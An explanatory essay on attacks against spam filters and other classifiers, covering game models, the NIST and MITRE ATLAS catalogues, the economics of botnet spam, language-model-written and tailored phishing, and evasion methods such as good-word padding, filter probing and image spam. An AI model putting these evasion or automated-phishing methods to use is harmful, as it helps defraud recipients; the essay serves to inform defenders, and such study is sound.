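Barreno and colleagues describe attack and defence as a game in which the defender first chooses a learning method, without having seen the attack. The attacker then chooses a procedure for producing inputs and, if he can influence training, another for producing training data. The method learns a classifier from the data, the attacker's procedure produces its inputs, and each side adds up its losses. The attacker's procedure for producing inputs can depend on the finished classifier.

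If the game repeats, both sides can use what happened in earlier rounds, and Gilmer and colleagues explain why this can help the defender so much. Suppose a spammer always misspells "pills" in the same few ways, whatever the filter does. His messages then follow a fixed pattern, and a defender who collects enough of them can train the filter to recognise it. If the spammer instead tests each message on the current filter and changes the message until it gets through, there is no fixed pattern to learn, because each new filter leads to different messages.

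A defender who cannot retrain has to withstand every input the rules allow, including ones nobody has thought of. Vassilev and colleagues describe how Carlini and Wagner got past ten published methods for detecting altered inputs. Gilmer and colleagues blame part of this history on papers that left unclear whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A detector that is useless against someone who has studied it might still be good at catching attacks already in circulation.

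How much retraining helps depends on how quickly the filter catches up. Suppose that a new wording lets the spammer send 10 million messages at a steady rate over six hours before the filter catches up. He makes 24 sales worth $50 each, so he earns $1,200 and spends $600. If the filter catches up in half an hour, he gets only 833,000 messages through and makes about two sales. He earns $100, which doesn't cover his $500 set-up cost.

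To retrain, the defender also has to find out which answers were wrong. Mail users may report a spam message within minutes, but a bank might not discover a false account until a loan goes unpaid. A filter that retrains on incoming mail also gives spammers a chance to influence what it learns, as in the watch advertisement example.

### What the public catalogues include

The current edition of NIST's catalogue, published by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025, keeps much of the Berkeley scheme but changes several parts. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It replaces the influence axis with a longer list of capabilities. An attacker might control training examples, inputs, source code or the model itself, or might only be able to send queries. The catalogue also records whether an attacker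 who supplies training data can choose its labels. A spammer who only sends mail usually can't, whereas an account holder who marks a message as "not spam" can.

The catalogue also defines the goals differently. In it, an availability attack is one that prevents people from getting timely and reliable service, which covers the slow-to-analyse images but not the blocked offer. Vassilev and colleagues put targeted poisoning under integrity because it makes the system give the answer the attacker wants. They add privacy as a third goal for attacks on classifiers. One privacy attack, model extraction, uses queries to learn about the model, which can give a black-box attacker some of the knowledge needed for a white-box attack.

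The catalogue's definition of evasion still includes the small-change rule, since it describes altering an input while keeping it similar to the original. The definition does not fit spam written from scratch or a stranger wearing a mask well. The catalogue itself lists masks and wigs among real attacks on face recognition, so a defender who relied on the definition alone could miss attacks that have already happened.

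*ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, breaks attacks into steps. MITRE bases it on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security teams. The July 2026 version has 16 "tactics", which are the immediate aims of each step, such as gathering information or avoiding detection, and lists "techniques" for achieving them. "Evade AI Model" and "Training Data Poisoning" correspond roughly to the two sides of the influence axis. "Verify Attack" covers feedback, and includes testing an attack on an offline copy, where the defender has little chance of noticing. MITRE is also more flexible than NIST about whether changes must be hidden from people, noting that attackers may not always care.

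Each technique in MITRE ATLAS has a maturity label, defined in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by these labels and that MITRE updates it every month.

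The labels suggest that real attackers prefer simple methods. MITRE marks changing an input by hand as "Realized", but rates white-box and black-box search methods, and attacks developed on a substitute model, only as "Demonstrated". Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 web pages about which a commercial phishing detector was uncertain. It identified 100 pages that attackers had altered to fool the detector, using simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. However, the sample excluded pages that the detector had confidently accepted, so it could have missed the most successful attacks.

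A maturity label does not show how common or profitable an attack is, since a single incident is enough for "Realized". ATLAS's technique entries have no field for the attacker's motive, costs or income. They list financial, reputational and other harms, but mainly by who suffers them. None of NIST's categories covers motive or cost either. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk to accept, because the answer depends heavily on the organisation and what it uses the system for. The same is true of an attacker's profits, so a general catalogue could hardly list them. But without them, "Evade AI Model" covers both a gang that opens false accounts for money and a prankster who wants to embarrass the bank.

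## Who sends spam and how it pays

The pill seller in the earlier examples writes his own advertisements, sends them and ships the pills. Spammers once worked that way, but by 2010 most had specialised, according to Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, a study of how spam makes money. The sender was often an affiliate, who advertised somebody else's online shop for a commission and rented hijacked computers to do the mailing. When a filter delivers a message that it should have stopped, any of these people may gain:

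| Party | What earns them money | What the recipient has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shop selling pills, fake watches or pirated software | Sales | Buy something |
| Affiliate | A commission, typically 30–50% of each sale | Buy something |
| Operator of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) | Rent from spammers | Nothing |
| Stock promoter | A rise in the price of shares he already owns | Buy the shares |
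| Phisher | Passwords and card numbers | Type them into a false website |
| Malware sender | Control of more computers | Run a program |
| Business-payment fraudster | A transfer to an account he controls | Believe that the request came from a boss or supplier |
| Marketer who denies being a spammer | Sales | Buy something |

The fraudster may also gain when the filter mistakes legitimate mail for spam. If it puts the bank's warning about an unusual payment in the junk folder, he has more time to move the money.

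Marketers are on the list because people disagree about what spam is. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) treat commercial spam that is neither deceptive nor malicious as ordinary advertising, and argue that some people want to receive it. A check for forged senders hinders phishers, who have to pose as someone else, but barely affects these marketers, who can use their real names.

### What one botnet earned

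*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale by infiltrating the Storm botnet. Storm's hijacked computers fetched message templates and address lists from a few central servers, and other hijacked computers relayed the traffic. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which became relays, and changed the links in the templates that passed through them. People who clicked these links reached a copy of the advertised pharmacy's website, which recorded what they put in their baskets and showed an error page at the checkout. These people would have received the spam anyway, and the researchers never asked for their card details.

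The pharmacy campaign ran through the relays for 26 days:

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by the receiving server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The team could not count the messages that reached an inbox, but it added its own test accounts to the address lists. About one message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, and none did at Hotmail. Many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective protection, so a good share of the visitors may have come from them.

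Storm's computers also reported which addresses had accepted a message. Hotmail refused most of the spam, so the operators could see that they had failed. Gmail accepted much of it and then moved it to the junk folder, so the operators couldn't tell from a report of success whether a message had reached the inbox.

The 28 baskets came to $2,731.88. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had intercepted about 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole campaign probably took in about $9,500 per active day, or $3.5 million in a year of continuous sending. A press report at the time claimed "millions and millions of dollars every day".

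Storm sent 12.4 million messages for each sale. The invented pill seller needed about one-thirtieth as many. He must make at least one sale per 5 million messages to cover the cost of sending them, so at Storm's rate he could not make a profit however many he sent.

An affiliate who rented a botnet for this campaign would have lost money. At the going rate of just under $80 per million messages, he would have paid almost $28,000 and earned about $1,370 from a half share of the sales. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam for their own profit. The campaign's addresses had almost the same mix of domains as those of the campaign that spread Storm itself, which supports this conclusion. If it is right, the operators' profit may have been small enough for a modest new defence to hurt them.

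All of this depends on 28 attempted purchases, some of which might have failed at payment. The count is so small that its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19 to 40. The researchers warned against applying their rates to other campaigns.

In a campaign that spread malware through a fake electronic postcard, one message in 265,000 led someone to run the program, about 47 times the response rate for pill spam. But Levchenko and colleagues later put the market price of a hijacked computer at about 20 cents in Western countries and a cent or less in Asia, so the 316 computers from this campaign would have sold for $63 at most. Storm's operators needed a steady supply of new computers because mail services share blocklists of machines that send spam. One blocklist eventually included 81% of the Storm computers that reported on their deliveries, and those not already on it typically appeared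 on it within an hour and a half of starting work.

### What it cost everyone else

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, used infiltration studies like this one to estimate that spammers and the shops they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. They estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, or about $100 for every dollar of that revenue. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference, gives the revenue as about $300 million, which would make the ratio 67 to one.

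Much of the estimated cost is the time readers spend on messages that get past filters, at a few seconds per message, so the estimate depends on how that time is valued. The comparison also understates the ratio of cost to spammers' earnings, because it sets American costs against worldwide revenue and uses revenue rather than profit. A defender who looked only at what spammers earn would therefore spend far too little on stopping them.

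### Why banks were a better target than messages

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part of the business that spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites and grouped them by the affiliate programme behind them. They then placed more than 100 orders for pills, replica goods and software. They could identify the bank that received the payment for 76 of the purchases, and only 13 banks were involved.

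| What the shop needs | How concentrated it was | How hard it was to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One Russian registrar had almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | One Romanian company hosted just over 10% of the web servers | From $30 a month, on demand |
| Bank account for card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the advertised goods | Set-up fees, and days or weeks of checks |

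The last percentage is weighted by how much spam advertised each programme, and is based on the assumption that each programme used the same bank for all its sites. The test purchases supported that assumption, with two exceptions.

Closing a website costs the seller some income, because visits continue for weeks after the message is sent. In the Storm study, about a tenth of visits came between a week and a month later. But a new site costs very little. A new bank account was much harder to get, and when the researchers kept ordering for four more months, only one new bank appeared.

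A spammer can make up for a better filter by sending more messages, but that doesn't help if a bank closes the account of the shop the spam advertises. The shop then earns nothing from sales until it finds another bank, even if many recipients have weak filters.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain online payments to the banks the researchers had identified. A few test purchases would keep the list up to date, and the issuers could update it faster than a shop could open a new account. The researchers expected political resistance, since the sales might be legal where the banks were, and herbal remedies were largely unregulated even in the United States. Visa later put pressure on such accounts, and one seller complained that some programmes were lucky to get half their payments through.

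### From pills to fraud

Spam made up 80–90% of all email in the years before 2012, when its share began to fall, according to Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013). Volume is a poor guide to income, as Storm shows, and a worse guide to harm. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors each message to its recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing accounts for 0.1% of phishing emails but plays a part in 66% of data breaches.

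Fraud has probably replaced pills as spammers' main source of income, although the evidence is indirect. Consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to a US Federal Trade Commission release cited in the paper *Send to which account?* (2025). That total includes fraud by phone, text message and social media, and leaves out unreported losses. If only 3% of it began with an email, that would be $375 million, well above the $200 million that Rao and Reiley estimated for the entire trade in spam-advertised goods.

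### How much spam AI writes

For *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025), Hao, Tran and colleagues at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda studied hundreds of thousands of malicious or unwanted emails that Barracuda had caught. They concluded that in April 2025 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, wrote at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the "business email compromise" (payment fraud by email).

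Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or AI wrote a given email, so the researchers needed a set of emails whose origin was known. According to KBI.Media's *New Research Finds 51% Of Spam Emails Are Now Generated Through AI*, they assumed that people had written every email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Under that assumption, any of those emails that a detector labels as AI-written is a false positive. The researchers also had language models write emails, to see how many the detectors would recognise.

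In general, if a detector recognises a fraction *t* of AI-written emails and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of human ones, and the true AI share is *s*, then the share it flags is

*q* = *st* + (1 − *s*)*f*, so *s* = (*q* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector flags 41% of this month's spam as AI-written. If it recognises 80% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, the true share of AI-written spam is about 51%. If spammers have moved to a newer model and the detector recognises only 60% of its output, the true share is about 68%. If instead people have begun to write more like chatbots and the detector wrongly flags 10% of their emails, the true share is about 44%. Testing the detector on emails from before 2022 can't reveal either change.

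The sample may also be unrepresentative, because it contains only mail that Barracuda caught and most of the recipients were in English-speaking countries. If AI-written messages slip past filters more often, the true share is higher. The share rose sharply in March 2024 and has gone up and down since that July, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. Large campaigns may weigh heavily in these figures, since a few big senders changing their methods could produce such a jump.

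Other estimates are higher. AutoSPF, which sells email authentication, quotes a 2025 report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, saying that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of social engineering worldwide. "AI-supported" can cover much more than writing the text, so this figure may not conflict with the lower one. Honest people use chatbots too, so neither figure means that AI-written mail is generally malicious. For the same reason, the email security company Mimecast built a detector to measure AI writing in all kinds of email.

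Spammers seem to use language models mainly to improve their existing methods. In *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), one of the researchers says that attackers were mostly fixing typos and grammar, not changing their strategies. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) adds that attackers appear to test different wordings to see which get past filters and attract clicks.

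### What tailored text does to the sender's costs

Language models could change the business more by making it cheap to write a different message for each victim. Czybik and colleagues tested this on about 7,700 people as part of a university's phishing awareness training. Their program searched the web for each person's email address, read the first five results, and had language models write a profile and then a message. Generic phishing emails got 3.9% of recipients to click, whether a person or a model had written them. The automatically tailored emails got 10.0%, and emails tailored by hand got 24.2%.

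Automatic tailoring cost about $0.03 per email. That is hundreds of times the price of sending a message through a botnet, so whether it pays depends on what a click is worth. The table uses the measured click rates for 1,000 messages and an invented price of $3 for each message that a person tailors. It leaves out the cost of sending.

| Message | Clicks | Cost of writing | Profit at $0.13 a click | Profit at $5 a click | Profit at $100 a click |
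|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 39 | $0 | $5 | $195 | $3,900 |
| Tailored by a language model | 100 | $30 | −$17 | $470 | $9,970 |
| Tailored by a person | 242 | $3,000 | −$2,969 | −$1,790 | $21,200 |

In the Storm study, a click was worth about 13 cents to an affiliate if he kept half of the sales revenue, so a pill seller is better off sending generic text. A phisher who makes $5 a click could never have afforded to tailor his messages by hand, but can now tailor them profitably with AI. A human writer may still be worth the money to a fraudster after large company payments, which could be one reason why the share of AI-written messages was so much lower in business email compromise.

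That last advantage may disappear. The program in this experiment used only freely available models on the researchers' own machines, and Czybik and colleagues describe its results as a lower bound. Heiding and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, found no gap. Fully automated emails and emails written by human experts both got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for a control group. Neither experiment measured how many clicks would have led to a theft.

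Cheaper or better-written messages don't help a fraudster collect the money. He still needs money mules, and if he has ten who each handle one or two transfers, he can collect at most 20 payments, even if his messages persuade 200 victims. If a bank finds and closes half of the mules' accounts, the maximum falls to 10.

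## Disguising a message so the filter lets it through

A spammer can reword his message to lower the score that the filter gives its content, but this won't get it past a blocklist of sending computers. How much rewording helps depends on how the filter turns words into a score.

### How a filter weighs words

The classic method is naive Bayes, which Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, called the most popular kind of spam filter in 2005. The filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in ham. If "pills" appears in 2% of spam messages and 0.1% of ham messages, its likelihood ratio is 20. The filter starts from the prior odds, meaning the ratio of spam to ham in the mail as a whole, and multiplies them by the ratio for each word in the message:

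odds of spam = [*P*(spam) ÷ *P*(ham)] × [*P*(word 1 | spam) ÷ *P*(word 1 | ham)] × [*P*(word 2 | spam) ÷ *P*(word 2 | ham)] × …

Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the prior odds are even. The pill seller's advertisement contains "pills", which is 20 times as common in spam as in ham, and "cheap", which is 10 times as common. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of 200 to 1 that the message is spam, a probability of 200 ÷ 201, or 0.995. The filter blocks anything above 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The pill seller now adds harmless words that are twice as common in ham as in spam, so each one halves the odds.

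| Harmless words added | Odds of spam | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.995 | Blocked |
| 1 | 100 | 0.990 | Blocked |
| 2 | 50 | 0.980 | Blocked |
| 3 | 25 | 0.962 | Blocked |
| 4 | 12.5 | 0.926 | Blocked |
| 5 | 6.25 | 0.862 | Delivered |

The advertisement still offers cheap pills, and the reader can ignore the other five words.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the words are independent within spam and within ham, meaning that in each group the presence of one word doesn't change the probability of another. This is the "naive" assumption in the method's name. But real words come in groups. If the pill seller copies "agenda", "minutes", "Thursday", "budget" and "attached" from a note about a meeting, the filter counts five pieces of evidence where a person would see only one, that somebody pasted in a note. The same mistake can hurt the spammer, because "cheap"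 and "pills" often appear together and the filter counts both in full. Graham-Cumming (2004), who wrote the popular naive Bayes filter POPFile, pointed out in *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a programmers' mailing list, that such filters accept a ham word wherever in the message it appears.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each word then has a weight, positive if it is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in ham, and the filter compares the total with a threshold. SpamAssassin's points work in much the same way. Filters of this form are called linear classifiers, and several of the results below apply to all of them.

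### Hiding bad words and adding good ones

Paul Graham, whose essay *A Plan for Spam* helped make these filters popular, wrote in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that a spammer can get past them only by using fewer bad words or adding more good ones. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu, 2004) divides the tricks then in use into four main classes. Most of the examples in this table come from *The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003), a catalogue that also records what filter writers learned from each trick.

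| Class | Example | How filter writers responded |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up words | "M O R T G A G E", or an invisible comment in the middle of a word | Join the pieces before scoring them |
| Obscuring content | "M0RTG4GE", or a web address written as one long number | Convert everything to a standard form |
| Random padding | Random words in white text on a white background | Ignore text that the reader can't see |
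| Informed padding | Words chosen because they are likely to be common in ham | Retrain often, and give spammers no feedback |

Disguising a word often made spam easier to catch. In Graham's filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" had one of 0.9998. The disguise therefore raised the odds that a message was spam from about 65 to 1 to about 5,000 to 1, a 77-fold increase, because honest people have no reason to write "V1agra". Graham admitted that the gap would be smaller for most users, since he wrote about spam and received a lot of legitimate mail containing the correct spelling. He thought that a misspelling would work only for the first spammer to use it.

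Spammers used these tricks heavily anyway. In his talk *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, Graham-Cumming (2004), a researcher at the security company Sophos, analysed 28 million spam messages from July 2003 to April 2004 and found tricks in 80% of them. But the share without tricks was growing, and he suggested that some spammers had realised that tricks made their messages easier to spot.

The content constraint limits how many bad words a spammer can drop. Graham asked how anyone could advertise mortgages without "refinance", "lenders" or "mortgage", which had spam probabilities of 0.9612, 0.9862 and 0.9995 in his filter. Multiplied as in the example above, the three words give odds of about 3.5 million to 1. A spammer who kept all three would need to add 19 harmless words, each with a ratio of 1/2, to bring the odds below 9. Nineteen words is only a sentence or two, so the success of this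 padding depends largely on whether he can find words with that ratio.

### Guessing which words are good

Wittel and Wu tested two ways of guessing which words to add to spam. They took one short spam message, an advertisement for a program that removes spyware, and added between 10 and 400 words. In one set of tests they drew the words at random from a dictionary, and in the other from a list of common English words. They made 1,000 variants for each number of words and ran them all through two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. SpamBayes labels each message spam, ham or unsure.

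| Words added | Dictionary words: ham | Dictionary words: unsure | Common words: ham | Common words: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 516 | 0 | 984 |
| 100 | 0 | 978 | 943 | 57 |
| 200 | 269 | 731 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 400 | 858 | 142 | 1,000 | 0 |

SpamBayes labelled 943 of the 1,000 variants as ham when each had 100 common words added. After Wittel and Wu added the original advertisement to the filter's training data, 735 got through with 100 words, and all 1,000 still got through with 200.

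CRM114 blocked every variant in every test, and common words even tended to raise its spam scores. Unlike a plain naive Bayes filter, it uses sequences of words as well as single ones, and Wittel and Wu suspected that the added words had formed sequences it associated with spam. A list of unrelated common words may well do so, since people don't write that way. A trick can therefore work almost perfectly on one filter and fail completely on another with similar training, and a spammer usually can't tell which filter a recipient has.

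The experiment used only one advertisement, and critics objected that the test messages had very short headers (the technical lines about a message's route and sender), from which most filters get much of their evidence. Graham-Cumming (2006) repeats this criticism in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, a review of the published attacks. He also gives 50 as the number of common words needed to beat SpamBayes, but at 50 the filter labelled 984 variants as unsure and none as ham. Whether the spammer succeeded depends on what the user does with unsure mail.

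Random words did even worse in other tests. When Graham-Cumming added them to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the copies got through POPFile. Lowd and Meek found that random dictionary words made a message look more like spam on average, probably because so many spammers already used them.

### Learning one person's good words

For a talk in 2004, Graham-Cumming tried to find out which words would get spam past his own filter. He sent himself 10,000 copies of a message, each with different random words added. Every copy contained a web bug, an image that the mail program fetches from the sender's server when someone opens the message. The sender can then tell that the message got through. He trained a second filter on the results to find the words the successful copies had in common.

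The attack found words that would get the message delivered if just one of them was added. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quotes a BBC report of these words, which included "Berkshire", "Marriott", "wireless", "touch" and "comment". The list surprised even Graham-Cumming, so a spammer could hardly have guessed it.

Readers of Slashdot, a technology news site, objected that the list was useless against anybody else. Each person's filter learns from that person's mail, so the spammer would need a separate list for every recipient. Sending 10,000 test messages to each of a million people takes 10 billion messages, more than 40% of what Storm probably sent during the 26 days of its pharmacy campaign. At the rental price of $80 per million messages, the tests would cost $800,000 before the spammer had advertised anything. The recipients would also have to open the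 successful tests with images switched on, so a mail program that doesn't load images from strangers defeats the attack. Another objection was that the filter would soon learn to recognise the part of the message that never changed.

These objections are much weaker when many people share one filter. Wittel and Wu noted that an attack too laborious to use against a single person might be worthwhile against a large organisation that uses a single filter configuration. Personal filters are therefore a defence in themselves, because they reduce what an attacker gains from learning about any one filter.

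Spammers also had easier ways to learn about one person. A participant in the mailing-list discussion suggested taking words from the victim's public web pages and posts. Graham-Cumming had already tried this on himself, and about 40% of the uncommon words he found near his email address were ones his filter had seen only in ham. Another message in *spam classification breaker* described spam disguised as a reply to the victim's post on a public mailing list, quoting the victim's text. Its writer had rarely seen this and pointed out that it cost far more than sending one message to millions of people.

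### Filter and spammer as players with costs

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned the contest into a formal game. Each player has a payoff. The spammer gains when the filter labels his message as ham, and he pays for each change he makes to it. If *A*(*x*) is the altered version of message *x*, and *C* is the filter, he chooses the alterations that maximise the average of

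*U*(*C*(*A*(*x*))) − *W*(*x*, *A*(*x*)),

where *U* is what he earns from the label and *W* is the cost of the changes. The filter's operator gains from correct labels and loses from errors, and can set a much higher penalty for blocking ham than for missing spam.

Against an ordinary naive Bayes filter, the spammer does best to find the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score under the threshold, and to make them only if they cost less than he gains by getting through. In the earlier example, he needs to add five words. If each costs him 1, the total is 5, so he adds them when getting through is worth 20. If getting through is worth only 4, he sends the advertisement unchanged and the filter blocks it.

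The filter can then take his strategy into account. For every incoming message *x*′, it works out which original spam messages a spammer would have turned into *x*′, and adds up their probabilities:

*P*(*x*′ | spam, after disguise) = the sum of *P*(*x* | spam) over every *x* for which *A*(*x*) = *x*′.

Few spam messages contain "cheap", "pills" and five words about a meeting before a spammer alters them, but many contain just "cheap" and "pills", and a sensible spammer would add exactly those five words. The new filter therefore treats the padded message as about as suspicious as the original.

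Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The results here are for a filter penalized ten times as heavily for blocking a legitimate message as for missing spam.

| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that expects him |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
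| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing all of it. The new filter cancelled out the effect of added words and blocked no legitimate messages in that test. It was less effective against synonyms, which remove bad words as well as diluting them.

These results depend on generous assumptions: both players know each other's costs, the spammer knows every weight in the original filter, and he doesn't realise that the filter has changed. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take turns for several rounds, but the game never settled into a stable state. Once spammers used a good word heavily, the retrained filter stopped treating it as good. The spammers then dropped it, so it became a good word again two rounds later. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

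### How many questions a spammer has to ask

A real spammer cannot look up the filter's weights, so Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much he could find out by experiment. Their attacker has an ideal advertisement that the filter blocks and one message that it accepts. He can send any other message to an account behind the filter and see whether it arrives. He wants to find the accepted message that differs from the ideal advertisement in the fewest words.

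Lowd and Meek proved that a spammer can always find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes if the filter is linear, looks only at which words are present, and stays the same while he tests it. The number of queries he needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of words. He starts with a message the filter accepts and treats every difference from his advertisement as a change. He undoes each change that turns out to be unnecessary, then looks for any single change that can replace two others, and stops when he can find no more improvements. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes still existed, at least one of its changes would lower the spam score more than his two weakest changes combined. He could then have replaced those two with it, which contradicts his having run out of improvements.

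A spammer doesn't need to reconstruct a filter to get a message past it. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the result is computationally intractable in the worst case. Keeping the weights secret is therefore much more effective at preventing their recovery than at blocking spam.

They tried the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, labelled by their recipients. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, another linear method, which sets the weights to separate spam from ham as well as possible. An attacker with a list of 1,000 common words typically needed about 25,000 queries and 34 changed words to beat naive Bayes, and about 10,000 queries and 12 changed words to beat maximum entropy. More than half of the disguises changed at most 17% more words than the minimum possible, and none changed over 50% more.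 These figures exclude the 16% of runs for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy that failed at the start because nothing in the body of the two starting messages could change the label.

A list of words that a spammer can add to any message is more useful to him than a disguise for one advertisement. In *Good Word Attacks*, Lowd and Meek measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past the same two types of filter.

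| How the attacker picks words | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses words that are common in other English text but rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Tests words and keeps the first good ones | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Tests words and keeps the best ones | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Each figure for an attack without queries comes from the collection of English text that worked best against that filter, and a spammer would not know in advance which collection that was. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but it was easier to fool once the attacker could send queries. A buyer comparing the two on ordinary test results would therefore have picked the one more vulnerable to these queries. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate partly because it gave some words very large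 weights, and an attacker needs only a few such words.

The number of queries worth sending depends on how many inboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek judged that 100,000 queries would be reasonable to get 10 million messages delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many for a filter with 1,000 users.

Adding random errors to the filter's answers would do little to stop an attacker, who could repeat each query and take the most common answer. Retraining did help. The lists of good words had cut the amount of spam blocked by 63–87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy, but after Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on mail that included padded spam, both blocked about as much as they had before the attack. The spammer in this test kept using the same list, so the result shows that a list stops working once the filter is retrained, but not whether the spammer could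 find a new one. Lowd and Meek only hoped that filters could be retrained faster than spammers could search.

### Putting the words in a picture

If an advertisement is sent as a picture, a text filter has no words to count. The email security company IronPort found that image-based spam rose from 1% of all spam in June 2005 to 16% a year later, according to Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006). *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection*, by Wang, Josephson and colleagues, quotes figures that put the share at 35% by the end of 2006.

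Defenders responded with optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts pictures of text into text. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, studied how to classify the recovered words much like those in any other message. Spammers then distorted the text, much as websites do in the puzzles that check whether a visitor is human. They added speckled backgrounds, moved letters up and down, and drew thin lines through words.

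Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured how well distorting the text in spam images hides it from a filter. They took 1,779 real spam messages and replaced the pictures with their own, using three kinds of distortion at ten strengths. People could still read the text at every strength. SpamAssassin's OCR module caught every undistorted picture. At full strength, two kinds of distortion reduced its detection rate to zero, and the third to about 66%.

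The complete filter still caught between 75% and 90% of the messages whose pictures had fooled the module. Its other rules checked things such as the headers, blocklists and any ordinary text, and they usually added up to five points without the OCR. With the spammers' original pictures, SpamAssassin caught over 80% of the messages without OCR, and the module raised this by only six percentage points. However, the evidence those other rules used came from real spam of 2006 and early 2007, and a spammer who had tested complete messages on SpamAssassin might have removed some of it.

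Wang and colleagues' system searched new mail for near-duplicates of pictures from messages that other filters had already caught, rather than trying to read the pictures. This works because a spammer has to send a picture in huge numbers, and although his software alters every copy slightly, the copies still look alike. The system set its match thresholds so that no known spam picture matched any of 100,000 legitimate images. In tests with 10 million legitimate images, it wrongly flagged fewer than one in 100,000. To escape, the spammer has to make the copies look different from one another, which takes more work per message and removes some of the advantage of attacking at scale.

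### A filter that tolerates misspellings

Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, in *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching*, found hundreds of versions of "Viagra" in a single collection of spam from 2005, including "Viaggra", "V|agra" and "visagra". Graham expected filters to learn misspellings one at a time, but if each version is rare, a filter may not see it often enough to learn anything.

One spam filter handles misspellings with a method adapted from biology, where researchers compare genes that have mutated. The filter splits text into short overlapping strings of characters instead of whole words. "Viagra" contains "via", "iag", "agr" and "gra", and "viiagra" still contains the last three. The filter also makes a copy of each string with its second character removed. The misspelling "vixagra" contains "ixag", which becomes "iag" without the "x" and so matches the correct spelling.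 A linear classifier then learns a weight for each string. The filter doesn't need a dictionary or any knowledge of the language.

Sculley and colleagues entered the filter in the 2006 spam contest at TREC, a series of evaluations run by NIST. The contest's main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen legitimate message would get a higher spam score than a randomly chosen spam message. On public English mail, this was 0.04–0.06% for their filters, against a median of 0.3%. On Chinese mail it was as low as 0.002%, against a median of 0.03%, but the team warned that the Chinese collection might be flawed because so many filters did well on it. They came second overall, though they did slightly worse than the median on one of the two private collections.

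The method soon became simpler. *Relaxed Online SVMs*, which describes a follow-up entry for the next year's contest, reports that plain strings of four characters consistently gave the best results on spam. A filter that uses these strings makes misspelling much less useful to the spammer. But it can't read text in a picture, and good words still count in the message's favour. The spammer can also stop using suspicious words altogether.

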